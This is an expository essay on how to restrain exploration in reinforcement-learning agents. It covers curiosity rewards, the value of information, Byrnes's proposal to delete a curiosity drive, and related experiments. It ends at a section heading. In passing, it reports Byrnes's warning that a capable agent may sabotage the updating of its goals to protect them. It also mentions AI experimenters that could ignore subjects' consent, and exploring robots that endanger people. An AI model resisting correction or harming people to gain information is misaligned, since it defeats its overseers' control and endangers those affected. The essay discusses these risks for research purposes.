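# Ways to restrain exploration that arises from planning

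## Seeking information as a means and as an end

Exploration means acting in order to find something out rather than to collect a reward the agent can already count on. It matters most in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical scores. A program that always repeats its best action so far may never discover a better one, so researchers have worked hard to make programs explore more. Sometimes, though, a designer wants less exploration, and how to reduce it depends on why the agent explores. The designer may have built in a reward for novelty, or the agent may have worked out that knowing more will help it with some other goal.

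A reward is the number an agent receives after an action, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action given everything it has seen so far. A planning agent chooses by predicting the consequences of its actions and scoring them against its goal. Its horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it takes into account. Its discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives to its hypotheses before seeing some evidence, and the posterior is the updated set afterwards. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its prior, updating as evidence comes in. When it plans, it takes into account that it will know more later and can act on what it learns.

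### Paying for novelty

A curiosity reward is a term in an agent's reward function that rewards novelty, surprise or learning for its own sake. Designers usually add it to the task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total reward as the task reward plus a bonus multiplied by a scale factor that the designer sets. A count-based bonus is larger for observations the agent has met less often, a prediction-error bonus rewards the agent when it wrongly predicts what it will see next, and an information-gain bonus rewards changes in the agent's beliefs. People seem to have something similar. *Causality in the human niche*, a 2025 paper on what machine learning can take from human cognition, reports evidence that the speed at which uncertainty falls motivates human curiosity more than the uncertainty itself does.

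An agent with a curiosity reward seeks novelty as an end, but novel observations don't always provide useful knowledge. The standard example is the "noisy TV", a screen that flips channels at random. An agent rewarded for failing to predict its next observation will keep watching the screen because it never learns to predict it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) formalise this problem in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. Their machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display blank. Playing with the display produces random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows, so inspection is the only informative option at startup. They proved that an agent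 maximising a particular count-based bonus over 64 or more steps always skips the inspection. An agent rewarded for surprising observations also skips it, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

Bonuses for information gain are less prone to this, since they shrink as the agent's beliefs settle. Exploration bonuses only approximate what the designer wants, but Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) argue in *BAMDP Shaping* that designers add them because common reinforcement-learning algorithms do not compute how valuable information is to the agent. A novelty bonus is a crude substitute for that calculation, and a planning agent that can do the calculation itself does not need the substitute.

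### Two buttons

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) describes a choice between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that is either always good or always worthless. Trying the risky option once reveals which it is. For example, a machine might have a safe button that pays 0.5 per press and an untested button that either pays 1 on every press, with probability 0.1, or always pays 0. The agent has 20 presses left, does not discount future payoffs, and receives no reward for novelty. The figures below were calculated for this illustration, not taken from an experiment.

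Pressing the untested button once lowers expected immediate reward by 0.4, since it gives 0.1 on average and the safe button gives 0.5. But the agent learns which button to use from then on. One time in ten, the untested button is better, and the agent gains 0.5 on each later press by switching to it, for an average gain of 0.05 per press. Nineteen presses remain after the test, so the information is worth 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, and the test as a whole is worth 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55.

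| What the agent does with 20 presses | Total if the button is good (0.1) | Total if it is a dud (0.9) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tests once, then uses the better button | 20 | 9.5 | 10.55 |
| Learns the answer for free, then uses the better button | 20 | 10 | 11 |

The 0.95 is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do with a piece of information than without it, before subtracting what the agent gives up to get it. The agent tests the button even though the table includes no reward for novelty. Exploration that arises this way is called instrumental exploration.

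The same numbers determine when the planner tests. Delaying the test by one press loses 0.05, so a planner that tests at all does so immediately. With nine presses left, the loss from testing equals the gain, and with fewer the planner does not test. After one test it has nothing more to learn, so it never tests again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter similarly observe in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in its life and may later stop because further tries are too unlikely to be worthwhile.

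An agent with a curiosity reward can behave differently on the same machine. Suppose the untested button is a dud that only flashes a random colour, and the agent receives a bonus of 0.6 for each unpredictable flash. The dud earns 0.6 a press against 0.5 for the safe button, so the agent keeps pressing it to the end. Observing what an agent does when only one press remains is a fairly clean way to tell the two motives apart. The planner takes the safe 0.5 because it has no later press on which to use what it would learn, while the agent with the bonus still presses the unknown button.

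Information helps planners in general, not just with these numbers. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent never expects to do worse by running a free experiment before choosing, and expects to do strictly better if the result might change its choice. Write g(k, j) for the expected reward of act j when the experiment gives result k, weighted by the probability of k. Choosing without the experiment yields max_j Σ_k g(k, j), because the agent must pick the same act for every result. Choosing afterwards yields Σ_k max_j g(k, j), because the agent can pick the best act for each result, and this total can never be smaller. On the button machine, the difference is the 0.05 per press.

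Skyrms lists the theorem's assumptions. The agent must be sure that it will update its beliefs correctly and then act on them. The experiment must use up nothing of value, and it must leave the situation as it was. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, where the value of an act depends partly on what the act is evidence of. But an ordinary planner has a default reason to seek information, and a designer who wants to stop it from doing so is working against that default.

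### Curiosity without a drive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a mind can investigate without enjoying discovery, because it can estimate that the value of the information justifies the effort. They make this argument in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that building superintelligent AI would be disastrous. They are responding to people who think that a mind with no delight in discovery would fail to learn what it needs. These people expect a superintelligence to be curious, and they hope that it would share other human values too.

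It seems that a planner can account for the value of information even when it cannot foresee the specific benefit. Someone might poke at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and find buried treasure, a benefit they could not have calculated beforehand. But human instincts about what to investigate summarize what has been useful before. Another kind of mind could study the same record, form the general idea of information that turns out useful for non-obvious reasons, and set aside some effort for it. It would always check strange noises, but check discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. The textbook formula sums over specific answers and their specific benefits, but a planner can also roughly estimate how often investigating a whole class of oddities proves useful.

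Soares made the main argument in an earlier post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He distinguishes curiosity as something people value for its own sake from the drive that evolution used to produce certain behaviour, and from the behaviour itself, which is noticing surprises and investigating them until they make sense. A capable AI probably needs the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value curiosity as people do.

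Soares says outright that an AI may develop something vaguely like a curiosity drive. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may end up with useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as happened with humans, and that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might form its own instincts about what to investigate. They think a superintelligence will most likely, though not certainly, seek information through plain calculation. A commenter under Soares's post raised a weakness in this view by asking how an AI becomes a superintelligence that can plan its way to curious behaviour. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes likewise thinks that early training needs a curiosity drive.

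That dispute is about how capable agents come to be, and the button machine cannot settle it. The machine does show that an agent that already plans well needs no bonus to explore. It may be hard to tell from the outside which kind of agent one is looking at because, as another commenter on the post noted, a naive observer can mistake optimal information-gathering for a curiosity drive.

### Reasons to hold it back

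A planner already accounts for what it loses by experimenting. Its calculation includes the 0.4 loss from pressing the button, and it wouldn't press the button if the loss were larger. Why, then, would anyone restrain its exploration?

One reason to restrain exploration is that some experiments lead to traps, situations from which the agent cannot return to where it was. Suppose the untested button in the example is good with probability 0.1, is a dud with probability 0.85, and permanently jams the machine with probability 0.05. Testing now yields 0.1 × 20 + 0.85 × 9.5 = 10.075 on average, against 10 for never testing. The planner still presses the button, accepting a 0.05 chance of losing everything for an expected gain of 0.075. That may be acceptable for a vending machine. But if the press floods the flat downstairs instead of jamming the machine, and the agent's reward doesn't include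 that damage, the planner values the test at 0.55, as in the original example.

Learning theory offers little protection here. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that most algorithms with proven performance guarantees rely in effect on trying every behaviour. They assume that good results later can make up for any error, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that algorithms that achieve the usual guarantees across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Refusing to explore can also lead to poor performance. In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward,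 and the agent cannot tell which is which. Without outside help or further assumptions, no policy can guarantee a good result.

Exploration also uses up resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend its first million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then switch permanently to the best one it found. This is sensible given its goal, since the search uses only a billionth of its galaxies, but anyone who wanted that galaxy for something else would disagree. In this deliberately absurd example, as with the button machine, a longer future justifies using more resources to explore.

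AI systems already run experiments on people. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designed psychology studies and collected data online from 288 participants with minimal human oversight. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that picks its questions by expected information gain, meaning how well the answers should distinguish between rival theories, and then recruits people through a crowdsourcing site. One set of nine experiments used 359 participants and another used 1,659. The questions were harmless and concerned coin flips and which object a speaker meant. But expected information gain measures only what the experimenter learns, so maximising it without limits would give a system no reason to check whether its subjects had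 agreed to take part. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues) raised this issue early, for autonomous systems that experiment on their users in services such as transport and healthcare.

### Where a designer can intervene

A lever is a design choice that can make an agent explore less. The button machine has several levers. The most obvious is the reward, from which the designer can delete any curiosity bonus. The agent that pressed a dud for its coloured flashes will then stop doing so, but the planner's 0.55 will not change.

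Time preference does affect the planner's choice. The agent loses the 0.4 now and gains the 0.95 over nineteen later presses, so a lower discount factor or a shorter horizon shrinks the gain without changing the loss. The agent's beliefs also matter, since the 0.1 is its own estimate. It has no reason to test the button if it is certain that the button is a dud, or if it gives enough weight to the risk of jamming the machine. A designer can also restrict the agent's actions without changing its reasoning, by covering the button or allowing a test only under set conditions.

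Finally, someone other than the agent can decide. A mentor is a trusted person or policy that can choose actions on the agent's behalf, and Plaut and colleagues have their agent consult one whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation. Judging by the table, a planner will sometimes do this unprompted. The expected total is 11 if the agent learns the answer without giving up any reward and 10.55 if it tests, so an agent that trusts its mentor to know will ask whenever asking lowers its total by less than 0.45. The agents in Prystawski and colleagues' experiments never had the choice of whether to ask. Stanford's ethics board had approved the studies, and the software automatically attached a consent form to each experiment.

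## Deleting the curiosity reward

Steven Byrnes proposes giving an AI a curiosity reward while it learns the basics, then probably switching that reward off once the AI is competent. His proposal is for a "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that would learn in roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. Nobody has built one, but most of the reasoning behind the proposal applies to reinforcement learning in general.

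### A drive for beginners

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, starts life producing useless outputs and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, gets its circuits from the genes. Among other things, it sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel and a human may have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel gets rewards for burying nuts and the human for gaining status, so they learn to want different things. Byrnes calls these built-in sources of reward innate drives. Getting out of debt, by contrast, is a goal that the brain constructs from its innate drives and what it has learned, because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt.

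The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its innate drives as code. Byrnes thinks they could leave out most human drives, such as hunger and affection, and still get a capable system, but that they would have to include curiosity. A system that starts from scratch knows nothing about the world or itself, so it needs an innate drive to learn before it can work out that information is useful. Curiosity may not be enough, since an undirected drive could leave the system finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes expects it would also need a drive to attend to human language and activity.

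The curiosity drive later becomes unnecessary. Byrnes gives the example of a knowledgeable AGI trying to invent a better solar cell. Without the drive, it would still look for new information and even surprises, because it would have learned that this tends to help. People similarly read very dull books to help them do something they want to do, even when their curiosity pulls them towards almost anything else.

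Byrnes also thinks a curiosity drive is dangerous in a capable system, because the system might satisfy its curiosity at people's expense. For example, an AI that finds someone in a burning house might be torn between rescuing them and finding out how people behave when they are on fire.

One commenter objected that an AI with its curiosity switched off would miss things during the rescue, such as a fire hose within reach. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen. AlphaZero has no such drive and plays well. Likewise, a sufficiently self-aware AI could notice that it was overlooking things and correct for that. The comparison seems weaker than Byrnes suggests, because losing a queen affects the result of the game, but an AI that never looks for a fire hose may never find out there was one.

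### Training without a bonus

Experiments support Byrnes's claim about the early stage. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to follow an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends the agent back, so it has to probe for the path and remember what it finds. In one version, each wrong step also carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for success, which was too small to change the best strategy. In that version, all six kinds of agent failed every test run without a novelty bonus. With either of two such bonuses, the five kinds that had a memory succeeded in 13% to 59% of runs.

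How much an agent needs a curiosity reward depends on how much it can already learn from the task reward. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded agents for each step of progress along the path, adding one of the two curiosity bonuses made four of the five kinds of agent perform worse. The success rate of one kind fell from 75% to 61%.

Accurate beliefs are no substitute for a curiosity reward. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot to run either forwards or backwards, without telling it which. It got an informative reward only once it was some distance from its starting point. The best plan is to go far enough in one direction to find out, and turn round if that was wrong. The researchers gave one agent perfectly updated beliefs about which task it faced. It scored −3.0 on average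 when trained without a curiosity reward and 824 with a suitable one. The agent learned its policy by trial and error, and without the curiosity reward it never found the strategy that its beliefs would have justified.

*Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, 2026) compares robots learning to follow instructions such as pushing a magenta dumbbell to the left. Robots with a curiosity reward learned significantly faster than those without one, especially on complex tasks like pushing.

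One of Byrnes's readers suggested avoiding the problem by starting from a trained language model, which already knows a great deal. That may reduce the need for a curiosity drive without removing it. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such an agent learning to mix paints in a simulated laboratory. When the researchers removed its curiosity reward, learning levelled off at a lower score. Halving the reward, doubling it or replacing it with a standard novelty bonus made little difference to the final result.

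### Two presses left

All of these agents were still learning how to explore, whereas Byrnes would delete the curiosity reward from an agent that already plans well. The button machine illustrates the effect. Suppose the agent gets a one-off bonus of 0.5 for its first press of the untested button. (These figures are again calculated for illustration.) Testing the button loses 0.4 at once and gains 0.05 on each later press. With two presses left, the test is worth 0.05 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.15 with the bonus, so the agent tests the button. Without the bonus, the test is worth −0.35, so the agent doesn't press it.

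| Presses left | Value of testing with the bonus | Value of testing without it | Does deletion change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.40 | Yes |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.35 | Yes |
| 5 | +0.30 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 10 | +0.55 | +0.05 | No |
| 20 | +1.05 | +0.55 | No |

Deleting the curiosity reward changes the agent's choice only when fewer than nine presses remain. In all those cases, the test lowers the expected reward from the task, so deletion removes the exploration that lowers this reward and keeps the rest.

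Deleting the bonus also removes some risky exploration. In the version of the machine where a press has a 0.05 chance of jamming everything for good, a planner without the bonus tests only if it has more than 17 presses left, while a planner with the bonus tests even on its last press. But with 20 presses left, the planner accepts the risk of a jam with or without the bonus. Deletion also cannot make it avoid a flood downstairs that doesn't affect its reward.

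This division depends on the planner's estimates being right. Suppose the button is good with probability 0.1 but the agent believes 0.04. With 20 presses left, it expects to lose 0.46 by testing and to gain 0.02 on each of the nineteen later presses, or 0.38 in total. It therefore doesn't test, although the test's true expected value is 0.55. The bonus would have made up for the agent's low estimate. Lidayan and colleagues explain some added rewards as corrections for mistaken initial beliefs, so deleting such a reward from an agent with poor estimates also removes the correction.

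### What the reward was paying for

Many curiosity rewards are a more serious problem than a one-off bonus because the agent can keep collecting them, and some reward experiences that teach it nothing. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) traces the problem to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and does not. A reward for surprise responds to both, so a strong enough source of noise can dominate it. Most methods for filtering out the noise need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data, and in the meantime the noise dominates early exploration. The paper describes the problem as still open. Its own method rewards improvement, measured as the drop in the agent's prediction error after its latest round of learning, and random static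 offers no such improvement.

The harm a curiosity reward does to performance varies. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports on a grid world where one room contained a noisy television. An agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that learned by aiming at a goal, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) describes a clearer effect in three mazes. With ordinary walls, agents rewarded for prediction errors did at least as well as agents with no curiosity reward. When the researchers added walls whose colours changed at random, some of the agents rewarded for prediction errors went to those walls, and performance fell in all three mazes.

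The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues isolates the problem. An agent that maximises surprise never inspects the machine, because playing with its display produces more surprise in total. At startup, either action produces one of four equally likely readings, which gives 2 bits of surprise. After that, the live display adds another bit every other step, from what the agent already knows is effectively a coin toss, while the display after an inspection is blank and adds nothing. Inspection also reduces later surprise, because an agent that knows whether the alarm will ring learns less from watching it.

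The count-based bonus fails in a similar way. An agent that inspects only ever gets at most two readings other than zero, and the bonus for another zero keeps shrinking. Viteri and colleagues found the same failure with empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe. Pressing a button changes the digit on a live display but does nothing to a blank one, so an agent that maximises empowerment keeps the display on.

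An agent that skips the inspection cannot make up for it by waiting, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. The agent that inspects loses no information, because it could generate similar digits itself.

Rewards for information gain do better, though not always. They lead to inspection at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Without discounting, every policy eventually collects the same total of two bits, so the reward gives the agent no reason to inspect. Viteri and colleagues also studied two rewards for how far the agent's beliefs move. These work in the alarm example but fail in a second one, where the agent can learn four facts at once or only three of them one at a time. When the discount factor is at least 0.9, both rewards are higher for learning three, because several small changes of belief add up to more reward than one large change.

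The proofs concern agents that maximise these rewards exactly, but an agent still in training might inspect by accident. A planner with no curiosity reward has no reason to prefer the live display, and it inspects if its goal depends on knowing early whether the alarm will ring. So on this machine, deleting a reward for surprise could make an agent learn more.

### What deletion leaves behind

Byrnes expects programmers to write an AGI's reward function by hand, so they should be able to find the curiosity term in the code and delete it. It is harder to find what the agent learned while the term was active. Byrnes's 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how learning gradually shapes an AGI's motivations until they approximate the future reward that a plan would bring. Deleting a reward changes what the agent learns next, but the motivations it has already acquired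 may remain.

The dud button that flashes random colours gives a rough idea of how long learned values might outlast the curiosity reward. Suppose an agent has learned that a press is worth 0.6, all of it from that reward. A planner that looks up its current reward function will stop pressing as soon as the reward is gone. Many reinforcement-learning agents instead keep a running estimate of each action's worth and move it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If that fraction is a tenth, the estimate drops to 0.54 and then to 0.486, so the agent wastes two presses before it prefers the safe button, which is worth 0.5. If the fraction is a hundredth, it wastes 19 of its last 20 presses. The agent also has to press the button to unlearn its value, so a mistaken value for something it rarely meets could last much longer.

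Byrnes gives a reason to expect remnants that are harder to remove. The brain does not seem to distinguish deeply between things people want as a means and things they want for their own sake. Byrnes used to take out a new smartphone to check Twitter, and after a while reached for it without knowing why. An AI might similarly come to like investigating oddities, and this preference could look the same inside the AI whether it came from a curiosity reward or from years of work on solar cells. Byrnes adds that AIs need not share this feature of brains, and vaguely imagines a system that labels each acquired preference with its origin.

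Another part of Byrnes's design, which may help more, has the agent predict separately how well a plan satisfies each innate drive. Simple hand-written code would then combine the predictions, perhaps as a weighted average. If designers set the weight on curiosity to zero, they would cancel both the curiosity reward and the agent's learned predictions of it, and the agent's plans would change at once. They could also see how much curiosity contributed to a plan's appeal, even if they could not understand the plan. Neither step would address a liking for surprises that the agent had learned to associate with another drive, such as the one for inventing solar cells.

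There is little direct evidence about what remains after the curiosity reward is deleted. In the closest experiment, Zintgraf and colleagues trained an agent to find treasure somewhere on a circle of tall grass with a mountain in the middle. The agent can search the grass, or climb the mountain, see the treasure and walk straight to it. Each step of climbing carries a slightly larger penalty, but climbing first earns more reward overall. During training, the agent received one bonus for unfamiliar combinations of position and belief, and another for visiting places where its predictions were still poor. The researchers gradually reduced the weight of both bonuses so that the finished agent would not keep exploring in this way.

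At first the agent explored the circle and walked past the treasure. Later it discovered the mountain top and stayed there, collecting a bonus while its score on the task fell. By the end, in all ten training runs, it climbed up only to look and then went directly to the treasure. Agents trained without the bonuses never learned to climb.

This fits Byrnes's prediction well. The agent stopped lingering on the summit and kept the exploration that helped with its task. But training continued while the bonuses shrank, so the task reward had time to correct the behavior they had reinforced. The bonus for poor predictions would also have shrunk by itself as the predictions improved. Deleting the curiosity reward from a finished agent, with no further training, would allow no such correction.

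Further training can also erase too much. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm using only a reward for prediction errors. After about 25,000 rounds it could reliably pick up a cube. By 70,000 it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began moving two at once. Many such behaviours disappeared as the arm's predictions improved and the reward shifted to something else. Groth and colleagues say that an agent later trained on a specific task might stay biased towards exploration or lose its earlier behaviour completely, but they did not measure how often either happens.

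Designers can avoid having to delete a curiosity bonus by using one that fades on its own. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a persistent bonus may bias the final policy. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a certain kind of bonus avoids this bias. It equals γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}), where h_t is the agent's history up to step t and φ is a score for what the agent has gathered so far. If φ never falls and has an upper limit, it can barely rise after some point in training. From then on, the policy that earns the most with the bonus is almost as good at the task as the best policy without it.

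They illustrated this with 100 levers, only one of which gives any reward. When φ counted the different levers tried so far, the agent tried more of them than it did without a bonus and then settled on the rewarding one. An agent with a bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the good lever and the useless ones. The one-off bonus on the button machine also runs out, so it cannot keep an agent pressing a dud. But it still leads an agent with two presses left to make a test that loses 0.35 on average, because the guarantee covers only the behaviour the agent eventually settles on.

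Choosing when to delete the reward is difficult. An agent that loses it too early may get stuck like the ones on the invisible path. If designers wait too long, the agent will be capable and still seek novelty, and Byrnes warns that such an agent may sabotage the process that updates its goals to protect its current ones. Byrnes would wait until the AI is intelligent and self-reflective enough to see for itself that information is useful, but gives no test for this. In simple settings, designers could switch the reward off in a copy of the agent and give it the two buttons. If the copy ignores the untested button with 20 presses left, it may still need the reward. If it tries that button on its last press, some of its curiosity remains.

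## Agents that explored without a curiosity reward

Unlike the planner on the button machine, most trained agents never explicitly calculate what information is worth, so we need experiments to find out whether they explore for the sake of a task. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained an agent on task reward alone. The agent had no curiosity reward to delete, yet it still seemed to learn to try out its options before settling on one.

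They expected this exploration to depend on three conditions. The task must repeat, so that early discoveries stay useful. The agent must remember its earlier attempts. Training must credit actions for rewards that arrive much later. They tested each condition by removing it.

### Repetition, memory and horizon

Rentschler and Roberts used Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, as the agent. They fine-tuned it with Q-learning to estimate the value of each possible next action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward that followed the action plus the discounted value of the best next action.

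Some tasks were bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between three arms that give a reward with fixed but unknown probabilities. The others were versions of Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find, where reaching the goal in t steps earns a reward of 1/t. An episode is one pull in a bandit or one attempt at a grid. After every episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so the agent spent an average of n episodes on each task. The scores below are scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and one that already knows the best choice gets 1. Memory is measured in tokens, the small units in which a language model reads its input.

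| Setting | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes per task, 1,024 tokens of memory, discount of 0.9 between episodes | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens of memory | −0.052 | no figure |
| Discount of 0 between episodes | little change | 0.408 |

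With 30 episodes per task, the agent beat two standard bandit methods. Thompson sampling scored 0.614, and a method that usually picks the best arm so far but sometimes picks at random scored 0.499. Rentschler and Roberts were not surprised, because both methods are meant for much longer runs.

The scores fall to near zero without repetition or memory, but they would do so for any agent. If the arms change after every pull, no agent can do better than chance. An agent that forgets results almost immediately can't benefit from them either. A score near zero therefore shows that exploring no longer improved the score, but doesn't directly show that the agent had stopped exploring, though an agent trained only on reward would have no reason to continue.

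*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument for the importance of repetition. It scores a policy by the best result it gets in a set number of tries. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent believes the left arm is the good one with probability 0.75. With one try, it should always choose the left arm. With two tries, repeating the same arm gains nothing, and the best policy is to choose the left arm only three times in four. Agents trained this way on a set of simple video games varied their actions more and scored higher than agents with a standard bonus for randomness.

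### Exploring with no later reward in view

The horizon result is harder to explain. Rentschler and Roberts used one discount factor for steps within an episode and another between episodes. When they set the second to zero, rewards from later episodes did not count in training. A bandit agent trained this way learns to value only the next payoff, so it should have no reason to pull an arm just to learn about it. Yet its performance barely changed, and its choices still varied at first and became more consistent with experience. In Frozen Lake, the agent's score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which was still far above chance. Both results are worrying for designers who hope to restrain exploration with a short horizon.

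Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was doing something like Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933. A Thompson sampler doesn't plan ahead. It draws one possible set of payoffs at random from its beliefs, takes whichever action would be best if those payoffs were real, and then updates its beliefs. It sometimes draws a high payoff for an option it knows little about, and so tries that option. As evidence builds up, the draws vary less and the sampler gradually stops experimenting.

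The button machine, again with figures calculated for illustration, shows how Thompson sampling differs from planning. A Thompson sampler gives the untested button a 0.1 chance of being good, so on each press it has a one-in-ten chance of drawing "good" and testing the button. Over 20 presses it has an 88% chance of testing it, and its total averages about 10.21, between the 10 for never testing and the planner's 10.55. If it hasn't tested the button by the last press, it still has a one-in-ten chance of doing so then, when no presses remain to use the result. Shortening its horizon would not change its behavior, because it never looks ahead.

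A network trained by Q-learning normally estimates only the average payoff of an action, so it has no range of possible values to sample from. Rentschler and Roberts think that a transformer, the kind of network inside a language model, may avoid this problem because its estimates shift almost at random with the details of the long record it reads. Those shifts could serve as random draws. They call the effect "pseudo-Thompson sampling" and acknowledge that they have no theory to establish it. They think it works less well in Frozen Lake because the value of a move there depends on a longer chain of events, and the network captures the spread of possible values less accurately.

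A simpler explanation may account for much of the bandit result. No arm in these bandits starts out looking better than the others, so the agent can try a new one without giving up expected reward. If the agent considers every payout probability equally likely, it expects an untried arm to pay 1/2 on average and an arm that has failed on its only pull to pay 1/3. An agent that cares only about its next pull will therefore move to an untried arm after a failure, and it gains information without seeking any. The variation in its early choices is also consistent with this explanation. Rentschler and Roberts measured that variation across trials that began with different random records, and those records could have determined the choice between equally promising arms. In Frozen Lake, even an agent that cares only about the current episode has to look for the goal.

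The button machine would distinguish between these explanations, because an agent that maximises its next payoff never gives up the safe 0.5 for an expected 0.1, but a Thompson sampler sometimes does. The three-armed bandits had no safe arm, so they cannot show which kind of agent Rentschler and Roberts had trained.

### Where the agent got its experience

Training on records of random actions also helped the agent, because it saw the results of every kind of choice without having to decide to experiment. Rentschler and Roberts removed the exploration bonus from the reward, but the training data still contained plenty of exploration.

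Before each test they also filled the agent's memory with random experience. They don't say whether any of it came from the task being tested. If any did, the agent started with information it hadn't gathered. It probably didn't know much about the Frozen Lake grids, judging by the one grid on which they mapped its visits. In the first three episodes there, the agent spent about 9% of its steps in holes and almost never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, it spent about 0.2% of its steps in holes and 2% at the goal. This change is better evidence of learning by exploration than the scores are, but it didn't happen in every trial. In some trials the agent never found the goal, and in others it found one early by luck and stopped looking.

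The random training data may have mattered a great deal, because an agent that collects its own data can learn not to explore. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) tested agents on a bandit with one arm that always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms averaged 0, but the best of them gave more than 0.5, so searching for it was well worthwhile over 100 pulls. In four of five training runs, an agent trained on total reward learned to pull the guaranteed arm every time and finished with exactly 50, while Thompson sampling averaged 123. When the guaranteed arm gave 0, so that agents gave up no guaranteed reward by trying the others, the same training method produced an agent that explored well.

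Norman and Clune attribute the failure to early training, when an agent doesn't yet know how to use what it finds. Its experiments only lower its reward, so training teaches it to avoid them, and it never gets the practice that would make them worthwhile. The same thing could happen on the button machine. An agent that tests the button and then presses at random averages 5.8 over 20 presses, compared with 10 for an agent that never leaves the safe button.

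Norman and Clune tested the fading curiosity reward that Zintgraf and colleagues had used on the treasure mountain, but in grids where two thirds of the hidden rewards were negative. It scored −0.2, no better than methods without a bonus. They got a score of 2.0 by training one policy to collect reward and another to gather information that helps the first. The exploring policy isn't rewarded for novelty itself, but it has little reason to avoid harm. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might endanger people while trying out a recipe.

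The best evidence that agents can learn to give up immediate reward for information comes from language models that get several attempts at a task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three attempts in a row. The model could read its record of earlier attempts, and rewards from later attempts counted towards earlier ones. In Minesweeper, it succeeded on the first attempt 44% of the time, compared with 52% for the best model trained on single attempts. Within three attempts, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 55%. The pattern was similar in an online shopping task. An agent that uses its first attempt partly to gather information would be expected to do worse on that attempt.

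Jiang and colleagues say their training "induces" exploration, but "preserves" may be more accurate. The original model behaved in the most varied ways, though not very successfully. Training on single attempts removed much of that variety, and training across attempts removed less.

### Language models that explore too little

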